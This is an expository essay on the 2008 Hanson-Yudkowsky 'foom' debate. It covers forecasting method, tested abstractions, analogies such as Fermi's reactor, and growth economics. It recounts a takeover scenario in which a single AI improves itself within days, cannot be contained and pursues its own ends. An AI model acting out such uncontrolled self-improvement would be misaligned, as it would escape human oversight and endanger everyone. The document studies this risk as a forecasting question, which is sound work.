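# Tested abstractions and the objection that "optimization power" was never tested: Hanson and Yudkowsky on forecasting an intelligence explosion

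## The 2008 debate and what divided Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky considered this a serious possibility, while Hanson considered it very unlikely. Both expected machine intelligence to change the world enormously. Much of their disagreement was about which concepts people should use to forecast an event that has never happened.

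Hanson wanted concepts that other researchers had already tried out on many known cases, and he took his from the study of economic growth. Yudkowsky used "optimization power", a concept he had largely worked out himself. It roughly measures how small a target a mind or other process can hit among all possible outcomes. Hanson objected that this concept had no record of use.

### The two men and the blog

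Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. His university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy, a doctorate in social science, and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He therefore had some firsthand knowledge of computing, but he said in the debate that he relied most heavily on the work of people who study growth.

Yudkowsky worked on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building an AI whose goals are good for people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the e-book that collects their posts, describes him as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the foremost researcher in that field. MIRI, his employer, also published the book. Early on, Hanson used "Friendly" in a post about whether one competitor would come to dominate the others. Yudkowsky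 objected that by "Friendly" he meant what a system ultimately values and does, however much power it holds. An AI could be stronger than everyone else and still be Friendly in his sense.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on *Overcoming Bias*, which is now Hanson's personal blog but was a group blog in 2008. Most of the posts at that time came from these two, according to the Alignment Forum's *overcoming bias* page. Yudkowsky and other contributors moved to LessWrong after it was founded in 2009. The blog setting partly explains why the two men answered each other within days, often in the comments under each other's posts, and why neither wrote out a complete case before the other replied.

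### What "foom" meant

The idea behind the debate goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

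The debaters used "foom" for an especially abrupt version of this, in which a single AI improves itself very quickly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful. This version is also commonly called a "hard takeoff". According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* page, progress would start to run at the speed of transistors instead of human neurons, and would rise rapidly until it reached physical limits.

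Hanson described the scenario, as he understood Yudkowsky to hold it, in *Stuck In Throat*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Sometime in the next few decades, somebody builds a human-level AI by getting a much cruder AI to make itself smarter. For a long while little seems to happen, and outsiders may not notice the project. Then the improvements speed up, and the AI probably goes from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week. After that nobody can contain it, and it achieves whatever ends it has. On this account, such speed is possible because an AI can change its basic mental architecture and humans cannot change theirs. The starting architecture also matters a great deal, because an AI that began with the designs of 2008 would take practically forever.

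That is an opponent's summary, and Yudkowsky restated an earlier one by Hanson in different terms. In Yudkowsky's own hurried version, an AI that feeds its ideas back into its own improvement fooms if it is above some threshold, and otherwise its progress stays flat.

Hanson found the speed of the scenario hardest to believe. As an example of the growth rate it would need, he gave a doubling every hour, which is far faster than anything seen before. The rest of the scenario also depended on speed, because he was comparing it with one team's lead over another and with the time others need to react. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading team is three months ahead of the next. If its AI needs a week to go from feeble to dominant, it will be dominant before the second team reaches the starting point. If it needs ten years, a three-month lead hardly matters, and rivals have plenty of time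 to copy what works.

### From June 2008 to the e-book

The first exchange took place in June 2008. On 20 June Hanson published "Outside View of the Singularity", which drew on past accelerations in economic growth. Yudkowsky answered on 23 June with "Optimization and the Singularity", a post that he called a down payment on his views, because he had not yet written the pieces it rested on. (In the e-book it appears as "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion".)

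The main run of posts came in November and December. Hanson began it on 12 November by asking readers to imagine UberTool, a company that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on repeatedly using the tools to improve one another, and to keep the results to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

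The next day Hanson offered a real example, Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for inventing the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he then led a skilled team that did so for years. His ideas had a lasting influence, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. A few days later Hanson turned to some people's fear that a small team of AI minds, or a single one, would rapidly improve itself and take over the world. He asked why that should be any more reasonable than UberTool.

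Posts followed almost daily. On 18 November Yudkowsky published "The Weak Inside View", about how to forecast something new, and Hanson published "Setting the Stage", which sums up where the two stood. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. The 2008 part of the e-book has 55 chapters, a few of them from June.

The e-book misdates "AI Go Foom", the post in which Hanson tried to state Yudkowsky's argument. It gives the date as 10 November, but the post opens with a quotation from "Setting the Stage", which did not yet exist on that day. "AI Go Foom" must have appeared on 18 November or later, and the LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists it directly after a post of 20 November.

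Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was that first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world" than first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. In a passage reprinted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson counts the audience vote as a win for himself but puts little weight on it, because in his experience contrarians usually win such debates.

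MIRI published its e-book in 2013. It contains the 2008 posts, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". Hanson returned to the argument in 2014 with "I Still Don't Get Foom", and in 2017 he and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to learn from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

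### What they agreed on

"Setting the Stage" contains a list of seven things on which Hanson thought that he and Yudkowsky agreed:

- Machine intelligence would have an impact, and carry a risk, with almost no precedent, and people should think about it now.
- Two routes to it are feasible. Programmers could write it directly ("hand-coding"), using a few big insights and a great many small ones, or engineers could run copies of real human brains as software ("brain emulation").
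- It will more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
- Many people say silly things about the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite of what they say.
- Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies.
- Long-run historical trends suggest something about the future, but not strongly.
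- Some people should be working out how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal. A writer for Econlib (2013), an economics site, agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places at once, but was surprised that Hanson so readily granted that superintelligence was plausible. Hanson relied on historical trends, but he also conceded that they are weak guides and that deep theory can beat trend fitting.

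Hanson saw a modest disagreement with Yudkowsky about which route would succeed first. He expected emulation to, and he took Yudkowsky to expect hand-coding. Hanson thought reasonable projections of existing trends put emulation about two to six decades away, whereas most of the older AI researchers believed that success with hand-coding was many decades off.

### The gap between 1% and 10%

Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put the chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%.

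The 10% is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky neither confirmed nor corrected it in the reply that the e-book reprints. Hanson also set no deadline for the event, which requires a single AI system, written directly by people, to rise suddenly and without warning. Someone who expects brain emulation to come first will therefore give a lower figure, even if he has no objection to the idea of rapid self-improvement. Some of the gap between the two numbers may come from this modest disagreement about routes, but most of it surely does not, given how much Hanson doubted the speed.

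This gap matters in practice because if the chance is above one in ten, making sure that the first such AI has good goals looks like one of the most urgent tasks there is. Hanson doubted the premises of this argument, but he agreed in *Stuck In Throat* that if a foom were coming and nobody could prevent all the other attempts, the only reasonable strategy would be to try to be first with an AI whose goals one really knew and had carefully chosen.

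### Where the estimates came from

Two terms from the study of forecasting recur in the debate. A forecaster who takes the *outside view* finds a group of similar past cases and expects the new case to turn out roughly as they did, without working through its details. A forecaster who takes the *inside view* reasons from the details of the case, such as its parts and the causes that act on them. Someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take uses the inside view by adding up the days for each job, and the outside view by asking how long the neighbours' renovations took.

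Yudkowsky thought each method suited different problems. When every part behaves predictably, as with the path of a moon rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome nobody has ever seen. The outside view does better on familiar kinds of projects, where people are too optimistic and unforeseen problems are common. Past cases give little help with something new, because people will only argue about which cases are similar. In such cases he recommended what he called the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes at work and drawing only loose conclusions, without exact numbers, on points where the evidence leans heavily to one side. He considered self-improving AI one of these cases.

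Hanson disliked this division and preferred to ask which abstractions a forecaster uses. An abstraction is a concept that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest, so that different things can be compared. His own came from economists who study growth. These abstractions had led him to see history as a few long periods of roughly steady growth, each much faster than the one before, and the change to machine intelligence as possibly the start of the next one. Together, he wrote, they suggested that a single AI was pretty unlikely to become superpowerful all at once.

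In "Setting the Stage", Hanson objected that Yudkowsky seemed to rely on his own abstractions, which few other analysts had adopted and which were not "proven over a history of applications to diverse events". Hanson thought that an analyst who forecasts something surprising with unfamiliar concepts has to show others how the concepts lead to the forecast. He did not say that Yudkowsky's abstractions were wrong, and he allowed that Yudkowsky might yet convince him of their value.

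Yudkowsky replied that Hanson gave him too much credit, since the intelligence explosion was Good's idea and numerous other AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson answered that he had not meant to suggest otherwise, but that the earlier descriptions were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail economists usually work out when they argue about growth. He asked Yudkowsky for the best presentation of the idea so that he could criticise it.

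## What Hanson meant by a tested abstraction

Hanson explained what he meant by an abstraction in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", a post of 19 November 2008. Yudkowsky (2008) had published *The Weak Inside View* the day before, contrasting "surface" extrapolation, which continues a past trend, with reasoning about whatever causes the trend. Hanson thought this was the wrong distinction. He argued that every forecaster uses abstractions, and that what matters is whether the details those abstractions keep suit the question.

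### The hammer

Hanson took the hammer, the oldest known tool, as his example. Someone who wants to know how much energy a hammer delivers can ignore most facts about its shape and materials. The length, the mass of the head and the share of energy lost in recoil are enough. Someone who wants to know whether the hammer is comfortable to hold needs quite different facts, such as the radius of the handle and how well it absorbs shock. Hanson went through about a dozen such questions, including these:

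| Question about the hammer | Features that matter |
|---|---|
| How often will a user miss? | Length and head diameter |
| Is it dangerous to hold up in a lightning storm? | Length and electrical conductivity |
| What does it cost to carry in a tool kit? | Volume and mass |
| Would it look good on a wall? | Texture and colour balance |
| Who will be holding it at a given time? | Who owns it and whom the owner knows |
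| When will powered hammers replace it? | Cost, weight and human effort, for both tools |

If a hammer and a mask have similar textures and colours, the resemblance is central for a decorator but useless to someone working out how hard the hammer is to carry. Hanson concluded that no feature, even a tool's colour, is deep or superficial in itself. Analogies go wrong when the features two things share have too little to do with the question.

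The creation of AI will differ in its details from everything before it, but Hanson claimed that, in terms of the growth economists' concepts, it is relevantly similar to the arrivals of humans, farming and industry.

Hanson's hammer example shows convincingly that relevance depends on the question, but it helps less with deciding what is relevant when nobody knows yet. Hanson could list the right features and expect readers to agree because people have long swung, carried and hung up hammers, but no one had that kind of experience with self-improving machines.

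Yudkowsky had also come close to agreeing with Hanson's main point before Hanson made it. In *The Weak Inside View* he wrote that whether a feature is "surface" or "deep" depends on the change a forecaster is trying to see past. His example was Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a fairly steady rate. He would not have bet against someone who extended the graph from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers would still be designing the chips. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of minds that think a million times faster than people, because the speed of human thought was one of the causes of the trend. Both men thought a feature's usefulness varies with the question, but Yudkowsky also wanted to know whether the causes behind the feature would stay the same.

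### Where the boundaries come from

Yudkowsky replied the next day. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008) he described an abstraction as a way of dividing up possibilities. Someone who uses one word for several things in effect tells the listener to "lump these things together for predictive purposes". He therefore did not accept that Hanson's vocabulary was neutral. Hanson had used "singularity" both for earlier transitions, such as farming and industry, and for the coming of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that a reader who accepted this usage had very nearly accepted Hanson's conclusion. One commenter answered that Yudkowsky's "optimization process" was just as broad, which is fair, since the term covers both natural selection and human engineers.

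Yudkowsky wanted to know how people had arrived at a category's boundary. Sometimes people group things because they notice that the things are alike. At other times they work out what produces a result and group the things that contain that cause. His example was the death of Socrates, who drank hemlock. Someone who has seen other people drink hemlock and die can predict that Socrates will die too, because he is human like them. A biochemist who has never seen a case can make the same prediction from knowing that hemlock contains coniine, that coniine disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle, and how organic molecules like it behave.

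The two predictions agree about Socrates, but they would differ if he had unusual muscle receptors that coniine could not attach to. The person who had watched the earlier deaths would still expect him to die, and the biochemist would expect him to live. But a biochemist with a mistaken theory of coniine might be wrong about every drinker, while the person who had only watched would be right about nearly all of them. Reasoning from causes does better when circumstances change, provided the reasoner has the causes right.

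Two commenters raised versions of this problem. One thought the comparison unfair because Yudkowsky had matched what a five-year-old might say against what a college graduate might say. Another asked how much either debater thought he knew about the underlying mechanics of what he was analysing. That was a good question for both of them, because nobody in 2008 knew how a human-level AI would work.

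Yudkowsky also argued that Hanson had been reasoning from causes in the hammer examples without noticing it. Hanson had said that volume and mass determine how hard a hammer is to carry. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long has hardly any volume but is a great nuisance to carry. Anyone can see this by imagining trying to fit it into a tool kit. In the lightning example, people already knew that holding up things that conduct electricity is dangerous, and they only had to check whether a hammer conducts. Hanson's examples never involved learning something new about hammers by grouping them with very different things, which is what he was proposing to do with AI, farming and industry.

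This seems right as a criticism of the hammer examples. Hanson answered in the comments that the concepts he had taken from growth economics were not "some arbitrary list of prior events". He then described the foom scenario in an economist's terms, as a mostly self-sufficient system whose overall capability depends mainly on its knowledge, and whose growth suddenly speeds up because more of that growth feeds back into further growth. He said economists have many useful abstractions for systems like this, which thousands of researchers had vetted over decades.

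This description of foom is also about causes, so the difference between similarity and causation no longer clearly separated Hanson and Yudkowsky. Both were talking about knowledge that feeds back into producing more knowledge. They still disagreed about whose concepts for that process to trust, and Hanson thought a record of use should decide.

### Test near, apply far

Hanson made his case for this standard on 3 December, in a short post with the title "Test Near, Apply Far". "Near" means the things people know a lot about, and "far" means the things they know little about. His argument goes roughly like this:

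1. People can invent new concepts and theories very easily, so the fact that somebody has a new one that seems to fit is not much of a recommendation.
2. To find out which concepts are useful, people have to vet them, and this is easiest in places where they know a lot.
3. In places where they know little, they cannot easily tell a good new concept from a bad one.
4. They therefore have little choice, when they deal with distant things, but to rely on concepts that have worked well on familiar ones.

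The third step is implicit in the post, but the conclusion needs it. On the first step, Hanson wrote that there are a "bazillion" abstractions anyone could apply to the world. His standard also requires an abstraction to yield insights that others do not easily give. A concept that fits every known case might therefore still fail if it adds nothing to what rival concepts offer.

Hanson's first example was prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Companies often asked him whether such markets could forecast topics in the distant future. He said they could, but that a company with doubts about the method should test it on topics where many similar forecasts fall due within a short time and other methods also make forecasts. For instance, it might run markets on next month's sales of fifty products and compare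 the results with the sales department's own forecasts. A market on the state of the world in 2100 would give only one result, in 2100.

His other examples have the same form. Someone with a theory of how Newton and Einstein made their great leaps should check whether it, or something related, explains more ordinary insights, because there are few Newtons and we know little about them. Someone who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the vast voids astronomers seem to see in the distant universe should ask where anyone could find or make some nearby.

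Whether something is "near" in Hanson's sense depends on how well it has been observed, not on physical distance. The planets were near when Newton tested his theory of gravitation on them, although they are many millions of miles away, because astronomers had recorded their movements for centuries and could measure them very well. Self-improving AI is far because there are no cases to observe, and it would still be far if the first one were due next week.

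The argument is weakest when it extends a concept from familiar cases to a distant one, because the concept can pass every familiar test and then fail when whatever made it work has changed. This was Yudkowsky's worry about Moore's Law. But Hanson claimed only that an untested concept is less reliable, not that tested concepts always carry over. To answer him, a critic has to show both that old concepts sometimes fail in new cases and that there is some other way to tell whether a new concept is any good.

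It is unclear how strict the rule is. The summary by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Test Near, Apply Far*, written when LessWrong readers revisited the debate, advised against new abstractions that deal *exclusively* with distant things. Yudkowsky's concepts easily meet that condition, since he meant optimization to cover familiar things such as natural selection and human engineering. Hanson also wanted the concept to have worked well on the familiar cases, and to have done something there that other concepts could not easily do.

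### How to vet a concept

Hanson did not explain in detail in 2008 how to vet a concept. On 4 December he said that Yudkowsky was wrong to keep using the word "verify", a very high standard, when Hanson had asked only for the lower standard of "vet and validate". He wrote about the methods much later in a blog post, *Vet Abstractions*. A reader's comment on the post discusses GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, so the post probably dates from that year.

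The methods are easier to follow with an example, and one of Hanson's own posts from the debate supplies it. In "Whither Manufacturing?", of 2 December 2008, he discussed the idea that large plants produce things more cheaply. For bulk materials there is a rough rule behind this. The amount a plant can process grows with its volume, while the cost of building and running the machinery grows with its surface area. Cost therefore rises as about the two-thirds power of output:

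cost ∝ output^(2/3)

A plant with eight times the output costs about four times as much, so each unit costs about half as much to make. A forecaster might conclude that production will always become concentrated in a few huge plants.

Hanson says the simplest way to vet such a claim is to check whether it holds in examples. It holds reasonably well for bulk materials. But in the 1970s, many people applied the same idea to computing. Processing was cheaper on bigger machines, so they expected everyone to share a few enormous computers. They had left out the administrative trouble of sharing, and customers eagerly bought personal computers to escape it, even though the processing cost more.

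One can also start from the examples, look for a pattern and ask which concept fits it. Doing this with factories and computers would show that size has costs as well as savings, and that transport, variety and the difficulty of coordination all affect where production takes place. Hanson's other methods check concepts for consistency. If a concept should give the same answer under some change, one can make the change and see whether it does. The two-thirds rule, for instance, should not depend on whether the engineer measures output in tons or pounds. If one concept is a special case of another, one can work the same problem with both and compare the results. If two different concepts apply to the same thing, each can be used to check the other. For example, an engineer's estimate of the cheapest plant size should bear some relation to the sizes of the plants that stay in business.

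Hanson offered these as a few examples and wrote that there is no general method. In his account, each academic field collects its own tests and teaches them to its students. He thought that people outside universities do much less of this, and that those in informal intellectual circles, including the "rationalists" whose conversation he enjoyed, often introduce new abstractions and test them less. He wrote that his main criticism of discussions of AI risk, which he had repeated often, was that people did not vet their abstractions enough.

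### Is wide use a test?

Hanson often supported his concepts by pointing to the number of people who had worked on them. On 20 November he spoke of thousands of researchers, and on 4 December of hundreds who had worked on them full-time for decades, "confronting them with each other and data". Yudkowsky was not impressed by an appeal to what a field treats as standard. He wrote that people whose financial models did not allow house prices to fall had also defended themselves by saying that everyone in the industry was using the same models.

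Wide use is stronger evidence that a concept is good in a field where bad concepts tend to be dropped. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a good concept has a 90% chance of surviving thirty years of use. In a field where researchers test hard and only 10% of bad concepts survive, survival multiplies the odds that a concept is good by nine (90 divided by 10). In a lax field where 80% of bad concepts survive, it multiplies them by only about 1.1, even if the concept has just as many users.

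In his later post *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson gave reasons to worry about fields that accept abstractions easily. He argued that educated people in general trust their abstractions too much, because society gives them more status for understanding and repeating what they learned at school than for noticing when it does not apply. He made an exception for the academics who run the schools, who are at least picky about which abstractions they accept. One reader replied that respected communities of scholars had been badly wrong before, in medicine until the twentieth century and in physics until the seventeenth. This reader thought the cure was a close connection to something people can check, such as experiments or mathematical proofs.

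The reader's point seems correct, and Hanson could accept most of it, since his list of methods doesn't include counting how many people use a concept. Economists' use of a concept carries some weight because they argue about growth in public, with data, and publish rival models. How well growth theory has held up under that scrutiny is a separate question, and economists disagree about it.

The hammer example raises a further difficulty. If the features that matter depend on the question, then a concept that has passed its tests on one question may still be untested on another. A decorator may have excellent evidence that colour balance predicts which objects look good on a wall, but that evidence doesn't help a removal firm. Yudkowsky made the same point about economics. A standard model might do well for a human economy that spends its usual share of income on research, but that didn't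 show it would do well when the price of research collapsed, which was the case he cared about. He also asked Hanson how many new assumptions a person could add to a standard model before it stopped being a vetted one, and whether Hanson could state the criterion.

Hanson never gave a criterion, and he probably could not have given a precise one. He could show that foom resembles the systems economists study, since in both, knowledge determines capability and growth feeds on itself. But he had to judge for himself whether the resemblance was close enough for the economists' abstractions to apply, because the economists who vetted them had not considered that question.

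### The 2008 financial crisis

Yudkowsky put two hard cases to Hanson in the comments under "Test Near, Apply Far". One was the financial crisis then under way. He called it a "black swan", a shocking event that few people expect, though not a very black one, since some people had seen it coming well enough to make money. He asked whether anyone could have done that by following Hanson's advice.

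Hanson replied only to the other case, but it is easy to answer this one on his behalf. Economists had long had concepts such as the speculative bubble and the bank run, and had applied them to many earlier crashes. Property prices had also fallen before, in Texas in the 1980s and in Japan in the 1990s. Anyone who checked a model in which house prices only rise against those examples would have found the fault quickly. The lenders' models were widely used but not vetted enough, so the crisis is better evidence against trusting popular concepts than against trusting tested ones.

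Still, the advice would not have made the crisis easy to foresee. A model that fitted decades of rising American house prices had a record too, and "rely on what has worked" would not have helped someone in 2006 choose which record to prefer. That person could have used the old concepts to see that a boom built on debt is dangerous, but not to predict when it would end. We also don't know what the people who made money were relying on. Some may have used new theories and others old ones, and a fair count would have to include everyone who bet on a crash in other years and lost.

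### Could anyone have foreseen human intelligence?

Yudkowsky's other case, the advent of human intelligence, was harder for Hanson. He asked how Hanson would have wanted to forecast it using only abstractions that could have been tested beforehand. He called this a way of testing Hanson's abstraction about abstractions.

Hanson replied that it is very hard to say what evidence would have been available to imaginary creatures who knew the history of Earth before humans. He conceded that some possible creatures might not have had enough evidence "to do a decent job".

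Such a creature studying Earth three million years ago could have tested its concepts on hundreds of millions of years of animal life. It would have known about natural selection, the relation between brain size and body size, and how food supply limits a population. With these concepts it might have predicted that a line of apes with growing brains would do well and spread. It could hardly have predicted cities or printing, because no species it knew of had built up knowledge over many generations on anything like the scale that humans later did.

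Hanson's own method would have been especially weak before humans appeared. In his 2008 history of accelerating growth, he counted perhaps four great transitions: animal brains (about 600 million years ago), humans (about 2 million), farming (about 10,000) and industry (about 200). An observer before humans would have had only the first, and nobody can find a pattern in one case. A forecaster today has four, which is better but still not many.

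This concession matters because a person who follows Hanson's rule will be late to recognise some of the largest events in history, which are the events a forecaster most wants to know about in advance. But a looser rule would not necessarily have done better overall. A creature free to invent concepts and trust them at once might have predicted a great future for the apes, but it might equally have predicted one for dolphins, or for ants, which have large and well-organised societies. Yudkowsky's question starts from the one prediction that would have come true. To compare the two rules fairly, a forecaster would also have to count the false alarms and decide how many are worth accepting to avoid missing an event of that size.

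### The dawn of life

Yudkowsky's favourite example of an event without precedent was the origin of life, which is older still. In "The First World Takeover", which he posted on the same day as Hanson's hammer example, he described the universe before life. Stars formed and burned out, but a star that burned longer or brighter did not pass on its characteristics to others, so everything happened by accident and nothing built on what came before.

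Then, by chance, a molecule (or perhaps a cycle of chemical reactions) formed that could make copies of itself. As an illustration, Yudkowsky supposed that the chance of finding this pattern in any one place was 10^-30, and that it then made 10^10 copies of itself, which raised the chance to 10^-20. He thought this increase, though large, mattered far less than what the copying errors led to. A few of the errors made better copiers, which spread and produced errors of their own. For the first time, there was a process that kept what had worked and searched nearby for improvements.

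Yudkowsky argued that no trend from the first nine billion years could have predicted this. A forecaster would have had to picture the causes in enough detail to foresee the new process. Hanson did not dispute the history, except that he thought life had more likely than not begun before the Earth existed.

In a comment on Hanson's hammer post, Yudkowsky argued that causal modelling can inform us about something unlike anything in history, provided that thing consists of "sufficiently similar parts put together in a new structure". His example was the dawn of life, which as a whole resembled nothing before it, although the atoms involved behaved just like all other atoms. He would compare the arrival of self-improving AI only to the dawn of life, and only to convey how large an event it would be, since one case gives no trend to extend.

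If this is right, it gives a critic of "Test Near, Apply Far" the method they need to check a forecast about a new thing without any earlier examples of it. The forecaster tests concepts on the parts and then works out what the parts will do together. Yudkowsky admitted that the second step can be very hard, and he did not claim that he would have foreseen the consequences of the first replicator. He suggested that a disembodied spirit who had watched the universe until then might have found it a neat trick for a molecule to copy itself, but would have thought the idea of a squirrel insane. He wondered whether he would have expected the replicator to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

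So the dawn of life is a good example of an event that trends could not predict, but it is not an example of successful causal forecasting, because nobody was there to make a forecast. Yudkowsky had said something similar in *The Weak Inside View*. He wrote that it would be interesting to know which method had the better record when trend-following and loose causal reasoning conflicted, but he found it hard to think of a historical case.

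### The first nuclear reactor

The first nuclear reactor is the sort of case Hanson was looking for, or at least close to it. Enrico Fermi's team started it in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Nobody had produced a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction before, but the physicists knew beforehand roughly what would happen and when.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of new splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. A reaction that starts at 1,000 splittings per round has 1,000 × k^n per round after n rounds. After a hundred rounds, that is about 370 if k is 0.99 and about 2,700 if k is 1.01. A small change to the pile, such as purer materials or a few more layers, can move k from below 1 to above 1.

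Someone who looked only at results would have seen the reaction die away in every uranium pile so far, and had no reason to expect anything else from the next. Fermi's team had built those smaller piles to measure how neutrons behaved in them. They could estimate k for a larger pile, and as they added layers to it, they used neutron counts to calculate which layer would make the reaction sustain itself.

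This case supports Yudkowsky's claim about known parts in a new structure. The reactor was new, and extrapolating from past piles gave the wrong answer, while reasoning from causes gave the right one. It also fits "Test Near, Apply Far" almost perfectly. Fermi's team tested the concept they relied on by measuring k repeatedly in small piles, where they could compare their calculations with the results, and only then built the large one. The case instead counts against the cruder rule that a forecaster should expect a new thing to turn out as the most similar old things did.

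In "Hard Takeoff", also of 2 December 2008, Yudkowsky used the uranium pile to explain how an AI that was improving itself slowly might foom once it got much more computing power. Adding uranium can take a pile past the critical point without changing how neutrons work, and more hardware might likewise take an AI past a critical point without changing its program. He wrote of a mind reaching "k > 1".

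The comparison explains Yudkowsky's idea well, but it doesn't make the idea as reliable as Fermi's forecast. Under his own classification, the reactor belongs with the moon rocket, not with self-improving AI, and he did not believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively. Fermi had measured k before he built the reactor, but in 2008 nobody had measured a comparable quantity for a program that rewrites itself, or knew how to.

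## The growth and diffusion theories Hanson relied on, and their record

Hanson rarely explained the growth theories he relied on. Growth economists try to explain where new technology comes from and how much it adds to output. Hanson used their ideas to judge how much a process that feeds on its own results can speed up. He also used studies of diffusion, the spread of an innovation from its first users to others, to judge whether the people who start such a process can keep its gains to themselves.

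### Production functions and learning by doing

Hanson and Yudkowsky met at a conference in Oxford before the debate, and Hanson suggested there that they discuss the intelligence explosion in terms of production functions. A production function is a formula that gives the output of a firm or an economy from its inputs. A common one for a whole economy is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. If K and L both double, output doubles. If A doubles, output also doubles, even with no added capital or labour. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they estimate how much of the growth in output comes from added capital and labour and attribute the rest to A, which they call total factor productivity. Any error in measuring capital or labour therefore distorts the estimate of A.

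The formula does not explain why A rises. In endogenous growth theory, technical progress results from activity inside the model, such as research or practice.

Kenneth Arrow gave an early account of learning through practice in "The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing" (1962). Aircraft makers had found that the labour needed to build the Nth airframe of a given type was roughly proportional to N^(−1/3), so the eighth took about half as many hours as the first, and the sixty-fourth about a quarter. Arrow proposed that whole economies learn in a similar way, as a by-product of investing and producing.

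Hanson relied on this idea in *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. He claimed that most innovations are small and come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories, so things improve more the more people use them. He also cited the law of diminishing returns. A personal computer doubles in power for its price every couple of years, but someone who uses it for word processing notices only a small improvement, because the processor is one part among many. Hanson reasoned that systems with more parts improve more smoothly, and that the world economy, which has the most parts, should improve most smoothly.

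Learning curves have a good record as descriptions. In "Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production data for 62 technologies and compared what several formulas would have predicted at earlier dates with what happened next. A learning curve did best, with a formula based only on the passage of time close behind. This is the sort of vetting Hanson had in mind. The result doesn't show that practice causes the improvement, though, because production usually grows at a fairly steady rate, which makes the two formulas' forecasts nearly the same.

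In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts, Hanson gave evidence that progress comes mostly in small steps. He said that the distribution of citations among academic papers looks the same in every field, and that the most-cited papers receive only a small fraction of all citations. He also mentioned a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. He granted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a jump, but thought that computing had seen others of that size over the previous seventy years.

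This is decent evidence that progress usually comes in small steps, but weaker evidence about its pace, since many small steps can follow one another quickly. In the same interview, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away, which assumes that research will continue at roughly its past speed.

### Research-driven growth and Jones's test

Paul Romer made deliberate research the source of growth in "Endogenous Technological Change" (1990). His model depends on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Only one factory can use a particular machine, but every chip factory in the world can use the same chip design, and nobody has to invent it again for the next chip. In its simplest form, Romer's equation is

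growth rate of A = c × S

S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and c is a constant. If 100,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, then 200,000 produce 4% a year for as long as they keep working. A government that permanently raised spending on research could therefore permanently raise the growth rate.

Jones (1995) tested this prediction by comparing growth rates with the number of researchers. If the prediction were right, the two should have risen together. The number of scientists and engineers in research had risen exponentially, and in the United States it was more than five times as high as in the early 1950s, but growth rates had shown no lasting rise.

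In a second paper, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, changed Romer's model to agree with these facts. One can write his version as

growth rate of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

S, A and c mean what they meant before. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 1/2, they make only about 41% more, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0, they become no harder to find, and if λ is also 1, the equation is Romer's. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same researchers can produce.

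When β is above 0, growth can stay steady only if research effort keeps rising enough to offset the growing difficulty. This happens when λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A, so that

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of S

If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still advances, but by a smaller percentage each year. Jones concluded that long-run growth depends on things that policy usually does not control, such as population growth.

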